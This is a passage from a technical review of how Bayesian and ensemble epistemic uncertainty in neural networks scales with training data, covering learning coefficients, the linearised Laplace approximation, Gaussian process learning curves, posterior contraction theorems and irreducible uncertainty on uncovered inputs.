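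Let K(θ) be the excess loss of the weights θ, meaning their expected loss minus the lowest that the model can reach. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(θ) is below a small tolerance ε. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, this probability shrinks as a power of the tolerance:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance is halved. In a regular model λ is P/2, where P is the number of parameters. A singular model has more weight settings that are nearly right, so its λ is usually smaller.

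| Excess loss near the best weights, up to a constant | P/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁² + θ₂² (a regular model) | 1 | 1 |
| (θ₁θ₂ − 1)² (the single neuron above) | 1 | 1/2 |
| θ₁²θ₂⁴ | 1 | 1/4 |
| θ⁶ (the model with predicted mean θ³) | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The single neuron has two weights but the λ of a one-parameter model, because the data can determine only their product.

The link to N goes through the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole training set, averaged over the prior:

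$$F_N = -\log \int \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\; p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Weights with excess loss K make the training set less probable by a factor of about e^(−NK). Only weights with an excess loss below about 1/N contribute much to the integral, and their prior probability is about N^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives λ log N. The full expansion is

$$F_N = N L_N(\theta_0) + \lambda \log N - (m-1)\log\log N + O_p(1)$$

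where L_N(θ₀) is the average training loss of the best weights, m is a positive integer that equals 1 in regular models, and the last term stays bounded.

The increase in free energy from one more example is the loss on that example when the model predicts it from the previous N. Its excess part is λ log(N + 1) − λ log N, or about λ/N. So

$$\text{expected excess loss} \approx \frac{\lambda}{N}$$

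When λ = P/2, the limiting excess loss of the Bayesian prediction, λ/N, equals the P/(2N) of the regular case. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) states that λ is at most P/2 in general. Non-identifiable weights therefore cannot raise this loss above the classical value, and they often lower it.

### Disagreement also falls as 1/N

Excess loss measures the distance from the best available prediction, which is the truth if the model can represent it. Ensemble disagreement needs a separate result. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, studies how much the log-probability of each training label varies across the posterior, and adds up these variances:

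$$V_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_\theta\!\left[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}[V_N] \to 2\nu$$

The sum of the N variances approaches 2ν, so the average variance falls as 2ν/N. The quantity ν, called the singular fluctuation, equals P/2 in a regular model that contains the truth. In singular models it generally differs from λ.

The same constant applies to new inputs from the training distribution. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proves that a single network drawn from the posterior has an expected excess loss of (λ + ν)/N, while the averaged prediction has λ/N. Averaging therefore reduces the expected loss by ν/N, because the networks disagree. When the networks nearly agree and their average is close to the truth, this reduction and the mutual information are both approximately half the variance of the log-probability,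 so the mutual information also falls as ν/N.

*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) equates the sum of the variances with the variance of the summed log-probability. The two differ even in a regular model that contains the truth, where the sum of the variances tends to P and the variance of the sum tends to P/2. Measuring the second instead of the first would give the right rate but half the correct constant.

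Watanabe illustrates the theory with a network that has three inputs, three outputs and three hidden neurons with tanh activation, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The network has 18 weights, but the data came from a network with only one hidden neuron. Watanabe drew 100 training sets of 200 examples and sampled the posterior for each. The estimates were λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9, whereas a regular model would have 9 for both.

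| In nats, at N = 200 | Regular formula | With the estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss, λ/N | 0.045 | 0.028 |
| Disagreement, ν/N | 0.045 | 0.040 |

The directly measured excess loss averaged 0.026. Disagreement in this network is about 40% larger than the distance from the truth, whereas the two match in a regular model. The experiment used a single value of N, so it tests the constants but not the rate. A model selection criterion that uses the network with the posterior mean weights gave −35 instead of 0.026, because the average of several equivalent weight settings is generally not a good setting.

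### Conditions for the result

Watanabe's theorems concern the exact posterior of a fixed model. They require a closed and bounded set of possible weights and a suitably smooth prior. The log-probabilities must also be analytic functions of the weights, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Tanh networks meet this condition in ordinary settings, but ReLU networks don't because ReLU has a kink at zero.

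A weaker result holds for ReLU networks. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) proves that if a smaller ReLU network generated the data, the expected free energy exceeds its minimum by at most a constant plus a multiple of log N. The multiple is half the number of parameters in the smaller network or somewhat more, depending on the layer sizes. This excess free energy is the sum of the expected excess losses on all the examples so far. If the excess loss kept falling as 1/√N, the sum would grow as √N and eventually exceed the bound. Power-law decay slower than 1/N therefore cannot continue forever in such a network, although the bound does not determine when it must end.

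The remaining condition is the hardest to check. The average log-probability ratio between the best weights and any others must be at least a fixed multiple of the average squared log ratio. This holds if the model can represent the truth or is regular at its best fit. It can fail for a singular model that cannot represent the truth, and Watanabe notes that the errors may then follow other laws. The condition also requires all the best-fitting weights to give the same predictions. The earlier model of a fair coin violates this because its two equally wrong values give different predictions. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data.

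If a singular network stays fixed while N goes to infinity, and Watanabe's conditions hold, its predictions still contract as 1/N. Non-identifiability changes the constant in front of 1/N and the shape of the weight posterior, which neither becomes Gaussian nor shrinks to a point. Rosso and colleagues are therefore right that the classical guarantee fails for overparameterised networks if they mean the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, but that failure does not rule out the 1/N rate for predictions. They quote the λ/N formula but call its connection to their measurements speculative, because real networks are both singular and unable to represent the truth exactly.

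### Why the limit may be out of reach

A guarantee about infinite N is of little use if no real dataset comes close to the limit. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 11.7 million weights, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. The regular formula gives

$$\frac{P}{2N} = \frac{11{,}700{,}000}{2 \times 50{,}000} = 117 \text{ nats}$$

But mutual information about a label with ten classes cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. The formula gives a value about fifty times this limit, so it cannot describe this network at this N. Reducing P/(2N) to 0.1 nats would take 58.5 million images.

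The singular formula might apply much sooner, because λ may be far below P/2. For the expected excess loss to be below 2.3 nats at 50,000 images, λ must be below 115,000, which is 2% of P/2. For an excess loss of 0.1 nats, λ must be 5,000, which is less than 0.1% of P/2. Even a small λ would not prove that the network had reached its limiting behaviour.

This is because λ describes the set of weights whose loss is within a vanishingly small tolerance of the minimum, while a posterior based on N examples concentrates on weights within a tolerance of about 1/N. Suppose a model predicts a mean of θ³ + 0.01θ, the noise variance is 1, and the true θ is 0. Until N reaches about a million, the cubic term dominates and the model behaves as if λ were 1/6. With much more data, the linear term dominates and λ is 1/2. In between, the excess loss falls more slowly than 1/N because the constant multiplying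 1/N rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

A large network may have many such weak directions, each starting to matter at a different N. If the effective λ grew in proportion to √N over the range of an experiment, the excess loss would fall only as 1/√N, even if the eventual rate was 1/N. A slow exponent measured on a real network is therefore compatible with Watanabe's theorems. Lau and colleagues describe work by Chen, Chang and Chaudhari in which a finite-sample version of λ levelled off at very small and very large N and changed sharply in between.

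### Estimates of the learning coefficient

The exact value of λ is known for only a few kinds of model. According to *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026), algebraic geometry provides an algorithm for computing λ, but how λ depends on network size is still unknown. Researchers therefore estimate λ by sampling.

The estimator that Lau and colleagues propose starts from a trained network with weights w\*. It makes random changes to the weights, keeps them near w\* with a restoring force, and records how much the training loss rises on average:

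$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = N\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\,L_N(w) - L_N(w^*)\,\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log N}$$

The average is over a version of the posterior in which β reduces the influence of the data. If the loss hardly rises, many nearby settings of the weights are equivalent and the estimate is small. This estimate is a local learning coefficient, which describes the region around one trained network.

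Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity such as ReLU. These networks can compute only linear functions, but they have many redundant weights. A formula that Aoyagi proved in 2024 gives their exact λ. For a network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which has 200 weights, the formula gives λ = 42 when the true function is a matrix of rank 2, whereas P/2 is 100. For randomly generated networks, λ tended to fall as layers were added, even though the number of weights rose.

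The estimates closely followed the exact values in networks with up to 100 million weights, but they depended on careful tuning. If the sampler's steps are too small or too few, the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large can make it too high or cause the calculation to fail. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on the same kind of network and found that those that adapt their step size to each weight were the most accurate.

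Estimates of λ for ordinary networks cannot be checked against an exact value. Lau and colleagues applied their method to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and compared training runs that differed in one setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss was close to zero in every run. Lau and colleagues consider the estimates useful only for comparing similar networks. We cannot use them to determine whether ResNet-18's λ is below 115,000, as the λ/N formula would require.

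The choice of β adds to the difficulty. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) estimated λ in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with Nβ set to 30 after a search over sampler settings. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, the formula β = 1/log N would make Nβ about 4,600. A smaller Nβ lets the weights reach regions of higher loss, so the estimate reflects a coarser tolerance for loss. This estimate can be enough to track changes during training, but it may differ from the λ that determines the excess loss at large N.

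Even an accurate estimate of the local λ would not determine how much the members of an ensemble disagree. It is estimated around one trained network, so it leaves out disagreement with networks that training might have reached from other starting weights. Disagreement also depends on ν, and Watanabe wrote in 2010 that the properties of ν were still unknown. Both λ and ν describe samples from the Bayesian posterior, whereas deep ensembles use optimised networks. Watanabe notes that in singular models maximum likelihood, the most extreme form of optimisation, has a larger expected loss than the Bayesian average. The λ/N and ν/N formulas are therefore not guaranteed to hold for deep ensembles.

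## Theory for models with more freedom than data

Networks such as ResNet-18 often have many more weights than training examples, so they may be far from the large-N limit in which the 1/N results hold. Linear regression is again a good place to start, because its posterior has an exact formula even when P exceeds N.

### Variance falls only in the directions the data explore

Suppose a linear model has two weights, each with prior variance 1, and has seen one example with features (1, 1) and noise variance 0.01. The example measures the sum of the weights but contains no information about their difference.

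| Features of the new input | Prior variance of the prediction | Variance after one example |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |

With P weights, the matrix ΦᵀΦ has P perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions in weight space. The eigenvalue h_i measures how strongly the training features point along direction i. If every weight has prior variance s², the posterior variance along that direction is

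$$\frac{1}{h_i/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2}$$

This is the parcel formula with h_i in place of N. If no training example has a component along a direction, h_i is zero and the variance stays at s². N examples span at most N directions. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*) prove that when P exceeds N, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in P − N directions.

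With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, at least 90% of the total weight variance therefore remains. Doubling the data can reduce this to 80% at best. If the features of new inputs point equally often in every direction, the same limits apply to the average variance of the predictions. When there is little noise, that variance is close to 1 − N/P times its prior value, so the slope on a log-log plot gives a decay exponent of N/(P − N). This is 0.11 when N is a tenth of P and 1 when N is half of P. An experiment could therefore find almost no decay because N is small compared with P.

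Maddox and colleagues examined the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix that describes its curvature around the trained weights. A few eigenvalues are typically large and the rest are close to zero, so the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the others. As with redundant weights, moving the weights along the flat directions barely changed the predictions on training or test inputs.

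It is therefore more useful to count the directions that the data have determined. Maddox and colleagues use a measure called effective dimensionality, which for linear regression is

$$P_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{h_i}{h_i + \sigma^2/s^2}$$

A well-explored direction counts as almost 1 and an unexplored one as 0. Inserting the posterior covariance into the formula for the epistemic variance and averaging over the training inputs gives an exact result:

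$$\text{average epistemic variance at the training inputs} = \sigma^2\,\frac{P_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

The classical formula has P in place of P_eff. If P_eff is still growing with N, because each new batch of data determines more directions, the variance falls more slowly than 1/N. The variance can be much larger at new inputs, since their features may have components that no training example covered.

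P_eff can be small in a large network. Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Among networks wide enough to reach almost zero training loss, the wider ones had lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss. Effective dimensionality also depends on how the network is parameterised. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the Hessian but not the function, so Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterisation.

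### The linearised Laplace approximation

A network is not linear in its weights, but it is approximately linear for small changes around the trained weights θ\*:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta^*) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

Here f(x; θ) is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network converts into class probabilities. J(x) contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight, and it takes over the role of the features φ(x). Combining this with the Laplace approximation gives the linearised Laplace approximation, for which Rosso and colleagues write the variance of the logits as

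$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = J(x)\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n J(x_n) + \delta I\right)^{-1} J(x)^\top$$

The prior precision δ is 1/s², so a larger δ means a stronger prior. Λ_n measures how much information the label of example n provides about the logits. For a yes-or-no label with predicted probability π, it equals π(1 − π). If the derivatives are equal, an example that the network classifies with probability 0.99 therefore adds about 1/25 as much precision as one at 0.5.

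In a classifier with ten classes, each training image can reduce the variance along at most nine directions in weight space, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 can therefore reduce the variance along at most 450,000 directions in the weight space of ResNet-18. Under this approximation, the other 11.25 million directions, 96% of the total, keep their prior variance.

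Rosso and colleagues tested the formula on a network small enough for them to compute the full covariance matrix. It had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units and roughly 200 to 250 weights. The task, called two moons, was to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. They trained the network on 5 to 500 examples, with prior precisions from 0.001 to 1, repeated each run three times and averaged the uncertainty over 100 test points.

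The average and largest eigenvalues of the data's contribution to the precision grew in proportion to N. The epistemic uncertainty curves approached a 1/N decline only at the larger values of N, after a bend whose position depended on the strength of the prior.

The method partly guarantees this result, because a linearised network is a regression model with P fixed features, and such a model must eventually reach 1/N. The experiment does test whether the features stay similar enough when the network is retrained on more data, since J changes with θ\*. In this small network they apparently did. But the calculation describes a Gaussian around one solution, so it gives no information about disagreement between separately trained networks.

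The scale on which one measures uncertainty also matters. Rosso and colleagues approximate the variance of a predicted probability as

$$\mathrm{Var}[\pi] \approx [\pi(1-\pi)]^2\ \mathrm{Var}[f]$$

For the same small logit variance, the variance of the probability is about 640 times smaller at π = 0.99 than at π = 0.5. If a classifier becomes more confident as N grows, its epistemic uncertainty in probabilities can therefore fall faster than its uncertainty in logits. The limiting 1/N rate is the same on both scales if the predicted probabilities converge to values strictly between 0 and 1.

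### Infinitely many features

A model with infinitely many features can describe a very wide network, as Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) recount in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets*. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows. Later work extended the result to deep networks. The kernel of the process, k(x, x′), gives the prior covariance between the outputs for two inputs. One kernel applies when only the last layer is trained, and another, the neural tangent kernel, applies when the whole network is trained. Whether an ensemble of trained wide networks has the same spread as the Gaussian process posterior is a separate question, covered with the experiments on network size.

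A kernel can be split into an infinite list of features:

$$k(x, x') = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \kappa_j\, \phi_j(x)\, \phi_j(x')$$

The features φ_j are uncorrelated over the input distribution and have a mean square of 1. The eigenvalue κ_j is the prior variance of the weight on feature j. Smooth features usually have larger eigenvalues than rapidly varying ones, so they come earlier in the list.

Because the features are uncorrelated, each weight is learned almost separately, and its posterior variance follows the parcel formula with prior variance κ_j. Adding up over the features gives the average variance of the predictions:

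$$\bar v(N) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{N/\sigma^2 + 1/\kappa_j}$$

Now suppose that the eigenvalues fall as a power law, κ_j = j^(−α) with α > 1. The data have largely determined feature j if N/σ² is greater than 1/κ_j, which is j^α. This holds for the features up to

$$j^* = (N/\sigma^2)^{1/\alpha}$$

Each of these contributes a variance of about σ²/N, which makes j\*σ²/N in total. The later features keep most of their prior variance, and the sum of j^(−α) beyond j\* is about (j\*)^(1−α)/(α − 1). Inserting j\* shows that both contributions are proportional to the same power of N:

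$$\bar v(N) \propto N^{-(1 - 1/\alpha)}$$

The number of determined features grows as N^(1/α), so this is the P_eff/N rule with a P_eff that never stops growing. If α is 2 and the noise variance is 1, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the variance only about tenfold:

| | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Features determined, j\* | 10 | 100 |
| Average variance, infinitely many features | 0.15 | 0.016 |
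| Average variance, a fixed set of 10 well-determined features | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The exponent approaches 1 for very large α and 0 as α approaches 1:

| α | Exponent 1 − 1/α | Variance left after 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 66% |

A finite network has finitely many features, so this slow decay eventually gives way to the 1/N rate of a fixed model. If the model contains only the first P features, the slow decay lasts until j\* reaches P, at N = σ²P^α. With 1,000 features, α = 2 and noise variance 1, the 1/N rate starts at around a million examples, even though the model has only 1,000 weights.

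### When the error falls more slowly than the variance

The posterior variance of a Gaussian process does not depend on the labels, as in linear regression. The error does depend on the function the model has to learn. Jin and colleagues write that function as a weighted sum of the features and suppose that the weights fall as j^(−β). They prove that the excess loss then falls with exponent

$$\min\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha},\ \frac{2\beta - 1}{\alpha}\right)$$

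If the true function is a typical draw from the prior, the loss and the variance share the exponent 1 − 1/α, a result that Sollich and Halees had obtained in 2002. If the function is rougher than a typical draw, the loss falls more slowly than the variance.

Jin and colleagues tested this with inputs on a circle and the kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases. The kernel's α is 4, so the variance falls as N^(−3/4). They ran the regression 20 times for each of four functions of the angle θ, and the measured losses agreed with the theory.

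| True function | Excess loss falls as | Reduction in loss from N = 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| cos 2θ | N^(−3/4) | 32 times |
| Sawtooth with jumps | N^(−1/4) | 3.2 times |
| θ² | stays constant | none |

The posterior variance falls by a factor of 32 in all three cases, so for the sawtooth the model's uncertainty shrinks ten times as much as its excess loss. The function θ² is worse because it contains a cos 3θ component, which this kernel lacks, so even an infinitely wide network can be unable to represent the target function.

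### Smoothness, dimension and loss scaling laws

The value of α depends on the smoothness of the functions under the prior and on the input dimension d. For functions of smoothness b, the usual relation is α = 1 + 2b/d, so the exponent becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{2b}{2b + d}$$

This is the corrected form of the rate Caron and colleagues gave for information gain, where b is the smoothness. Roughly, b = 1 means a function has no jumps and a bounded slope, and b = 2 means its slope also changes at a bounded rate. Learning is slower in high dimensions because the data must cover more ways in which inputs can differ.

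Jin and colleagues cite a result by Velikanov and Yarotsky that α = 1 + 1/d for the neural tangent kernel of infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and d inputs. The variance exponent is then 1/(d + 1), which is 0.5 for one input, 0.09 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, it would be 0.0003, but this is probably far too low because real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

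Test losses provide indirect evidence about α. Test loss falls roughly as a power of N, often towards a positive floor. In older measurements cited by Jin and colleagues, the exponent ranges from 0.07 to 0.35, depending on the data and the algorithm. If the prior were correct, the variance would have the same exponent, and α would lie between 1.08 and 1.54. Reducing the epistemic variance to a tenth would then take about 700 times as much data with an exponent of 0.35, and almost 200 trillion times as much with an exponent of 0.07.

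The loss exponent alone does not determine the uncertainty exponent, because the true function may be rougher than the prior expects. Under the assumptions of Jin and colleagues, the loss cannot fall faster than the variance, so the loss exponent is only a lower limit on the uncertainty exponent. Rosso and colleagues point to work that links loss exponents to the spectrum of the data and to its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the inputs vary. They have no formula that predicts the uncertainty exponent of a real network.

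### Contraction theorems for deep networks

Gaussian processes keep their features fixed, while deep networks learn theirs from the data. Statisticians have studied that case with posterior contraction theorems, which bound how far the posterior can be from the true function f₀. A posterior contracts at rate ε_N if

$$\Pi\left(\|f - f_0\| > M_N\,\varepsilon_N \mid D\right) \to 0 \quad \text{for every } M_N \to \infty$$

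In words, almost all of the posterior probability ends up on functions whose distance from the truth is not much more than ε_N. For a true function with smoothness b and d inputs, the best possible rate is

$$\varepsilon_N = N^{-b/(2b+d)}$$

No method can converge faster for every function of that smoothness. The rate is for a distance, and a variance scales as a distance squared, so the matching exponent for a variance is 2b/(2b + d), the same as for the Gaussian process.

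The rate follows from a rough calculation. A suitable network with s non-zero weights can approximate the true function with a squared error of about s^(−2b/d). Learning those weights from N examples adds an error of about s/N. The sum is smallest when the two errors are about equal, at s = N^(d/(2b+d)). Each error is then about N^(−2b/(2b+d)). For b = 2 and d = 4, the best number of weights is about √N, or 100 weights for 10,000 examples, and the squared error falls as 1/√N.

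Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, proved that deep ReLU networks achieve this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Their spike-and-slab prior sets each weight to exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws it uniformly between −1 and 1. The number of layers grows as log N. The width and the number of non-zero weights have their own priors, so the user does not need to know how smooth the true function is. As N grows, the posterior probability of networks larger than necessary goes to zero. The theorem covers the distance to the true function only at the training inputs.

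*Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) notes that the prior heavily affects the rates of models without a fixed number of parameters, unlike those of regular models. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the spike-and-slab prior, which is hard to use because a sampler must search a huge number of patterns of zeros. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, pointed out that no theorem covered independent Gaussian priors, the most common choice in practice. The obstacle was that the known network approximations of smooth functions needed either many zeros or very large weights, which a Gaussian prior makes extremely improbable. They constructed approximations with all connections present and bounded weights, and proved the near-optimal rate for Gaussian priors.

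*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (Castillo and Egels, 2024) uses priors under which a few very large weights are plausible. With these priors, the posterior adapts to structure in the true function as well as to its smoothness. Suppose a function combines 64 variables in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and so on, and every step has smoothness 1. The general exponent for the squared error is 2/(2 + 64), or about 0.03, but this structure raises it to 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, because each step depends on only two variables. The theorems also cover inputs that lie on a low-dimensional set, as photographs may. Most of these results concern a fractional posterior, which counts each example as less than one. In Gaussian regression, counting each example as half doubles the variance at large N but leaves the exponent unchanged.

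More recent papers extend the theory to other settings. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) treats functions whose smoothness can vary from place to place. *Feature Preserving Shrinkage on Bayesian Neural Networks via the R2D2 Prior* (2025) covers a prior that pulls most weights close to zero. *Posterior Concentration of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Elliptic PDEs* (2026) applies the approach to networks that solve differential equations.

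Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, observe that the priors in the main earlier theorems for deep networks all change with N, through the size of the network or the scale of its weights. This is awkward because a belief held before seeing any data should not depend on how much data will arrive. They prove the near-optimal rate for one prior that is the same at every N, but only for one hidden layer, smoothness up to 1 and a fractional posterior. This prior makes the network's width random, so the posterior can move to wider networks as data accumulate. They leave deep networks and ordinary posteriors with a fixed prior as open problems.

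| Theorem | Networks | Prior on the weights | Prior changes with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polson and Ročková | deep, mostly zero weights | zero or uniform | yes |
| Kong and Kim | deep, fully connected | many kinds, including Gaussian | yes |
| Castillo and Egels | deep, fully connected | heavy-tailed | yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | one hidden layer, random width | Gaussian, uniform or Student t | no |

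### How far the theorems are from trained networks

A contraction theorem sets an upper limit on the spread of the posterior but does not guarantee that the spread is as large as the error. Nguyen and colleagues fitted networks to |sin 2πx|^b, a function with sharp cusps, for b = 1/2 and b = 1, with N from 64 to 4,096. Between the two largest sample sizes, the mean squared error fell with exponents of 0.75 and 0.71, faster than the theoretical 0.5 and 0.67. The theoretical rates cover the hardest functions of a given smoothness, whereas these two functions are rough only at isolated points. Yet in all the example fits they display, the 95% posterior interval at the central cusp missed the true value. They note that the theorem gives no guarantee about such intervals. *Bernstein–von Mises* results could provide one for some quantities, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*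 (2020) starts such an analysis from the rate of Polson and Ročková.

In the theory of Polson and Ročková, the number of non-zero weights also grows more slowly than N, while engineers often train networks with hundreds of weights per example. For ten inputs and smoothness 1, their limit on the number of non-zero weights contains a constant factor of 94 × 10² × 2²⁰, or about 10 billion, before accounting for width and depth. The limit may be far higher than necessary, but the proof gives no reason to expect the asymptotic rate at ordinary values of N.

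Most of the results also assume that the exact posterior, ordinary or fractional, can be computed. Castillo and Egels prove the same rates for variational inference with an independent distribution for each weight, which is closer to practice. But their guarantee applies to the best approximation of that form, which an optimiser may fail to find.

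## Theory for inputs the training data do not cover

The contraction theorems describe predictions at the training inputs or at new inputs from the same source. A warning system also has to work on inputs from other sources. In linear regression, uncertainty shrinks as 1/N even far from the data, because the same few weights determine the prediction at every input. But a prediction can also depend on something the training data contain no information about.

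### A hidden bit

In Young's minimal example, the input is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Labels at input 0 are independent coin flips unrelated to J, while the label at input 1 equals J. All the training examples have input 0, and the model must predict the label at input 1.

Suppose the model knows all of these rules but not the value of J. It gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Anyone who knew J could predict the label perfectly, so the aleatoric part is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic. The training labels have the same distribution whichever value J has, so the posterior for J stays at 50–50 however many training examples the model sees. The scaling exponent is therefore exactly 0. A single example with input 1 would reveal J and remove all the uncertainty.

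In a noisy version, the label at input 1 differs from J with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, the epistemic part is 0.37 nats, again for any number of examples with input 0. One example with input 1 lowers it to 0.15 nats on average, and another lowers it to 0.08. Young proves that after k such examples it is at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^k$$

which is 0.6^k here, or 0.006 nats after ten examples.

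### Three parts instead of two

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away. Young proves that this definition is incompatible with the mutual information measure if "data" means more examples from the training distribution. In the noiseless example, mutual information classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, but no number of training examples reduces it, so it doesn't meet the definition. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, it would have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero.

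Young concludes that reducibility depends on where the new data come from. Let 𝒜 be a set of permitted plans for collecting data. The epistemic uncertainty that remains irreducible under 𝒜 is the lowest level that any of these plans can reach:

$$\mathrm{EU}^{\mathcal A}_\infty = \inf_{a \in \mathcal A,\; k \ge 0} \mathbb{E}\, I(J;\, Y_\star \mid D,\, Z^a_{1:k})$$

Here Y⋆ is the label to predict, D is the training set, and Z contains the k extra examples that plan a collects. This divides the total uncertainty into three parts:

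| Part | What removes it | Amount in the example with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | nothing | 0.33 nats |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | more data from the same source | 0 |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | data from a different source | 0.37 nats |

An engineer who sees only a single number for epistemic uncertainty can't tell whether to collect more data of the same kind or data of a different kind. In this example, spending the whole budget on the same kind would achieve nothing.

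### When the training data overlap slightly with the new inputs

Real training sets often contain a few examples of an unusual kind. Suppose a fraction η of the training examples have input 1. In the noiseless version, the uncertainty stays at log 2 until the first of these arrives and then drops to zero. The probability that N examples include none is (1 − η)^N, so the average uncertainty is

$$(1-\eta)^N \log 2 \approx e^{-\eta N}\log 2$$

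The slope of this curve on a log-log plot gives an exponent of about ηN, which changes with N:

| η = 0.001 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average epistemic uncertainty (nats) | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.00003 |
| Exponent at that point | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Young proves a similar result for noisy labels. At least a quarter of the initial uncertainty remains as long as Nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most 1/2. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this holds up to about 780 examples. The model therefore needs on the order of 1/η examples before it learns much about the rare kind. The two definitions strictly conflict only when η is zero, because any overlap eventually removes the uncertainty. For an engineer whose N is far below 1/η, it hardly matters whether η is zero or just small.

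Rare kinds of input can also produce a slow power law on familiar test data. Suppose there are many kinds, each with its own hidden bit, and the share of kind j in the data is proportional to j^(−a) with a > 1. The uncertainty for each kind falls exponentially with N, but the average weighted by these shares falls as N^(−(1 − 1/a)), or as 1/√N if a is 2. A Gaussian process whose eigenvalues fall as j^(−a) has the same exponent.

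### Can more data increase epistemic uncertainty?

Young derives an exact formula for how much a new observation Z reduces epistemic uncertainty on average:

$$\text{reduction} = \mathbb{E}\,I(J; Z \mid D) - \mathbb{E}\,I(J; Z \mid Y_\star, D)$$

The first term is the information that Z provides about J. The second is the information that Z would provide about J if the label Y⋆ were already known. When examples from the training distribution provide no information about J, the first term is zero and the reduction is zero or negative, so these examples either leave the epistemic uncertainty unchanged or increase it.

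Mutual information increases with N in an example with two Gaussian process priors. The priors are identical for inputs between −3 and 3, where all the training data lie. Outside that range, one prior allows larger function values, 25% larger at x = 4. The mutual information between the label at x = 4 and the choice of prior rose from 0.01154 nats at N = 2 to 0.01446 nats at N = 32. Young averaged over 2,000 training sets in each of ten repeats, and the average rose each time N increased.

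The increase occurs because more data near the edge at 3 let the model extrapolate to x = 4. With very little data, both priors predict an average close to zero there and differ mainly in the spread around it. With more data, if one prior predicts a value of 1, the other predicts 1.25, so it matters more which prior is right. At x = 8, which is too far away for useful extrapolation, the mutual information stayed at 0.1155.

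This calculation counts only uncertainty about which prior is right as epistemic. It assigns uncertainty about the function itself to the other part of the split, and that uncertainty does shrink. Under the prior with the smaller values, one reading at x = 3 reduces the variance of the function at x = 4 from 1 to 0.65.

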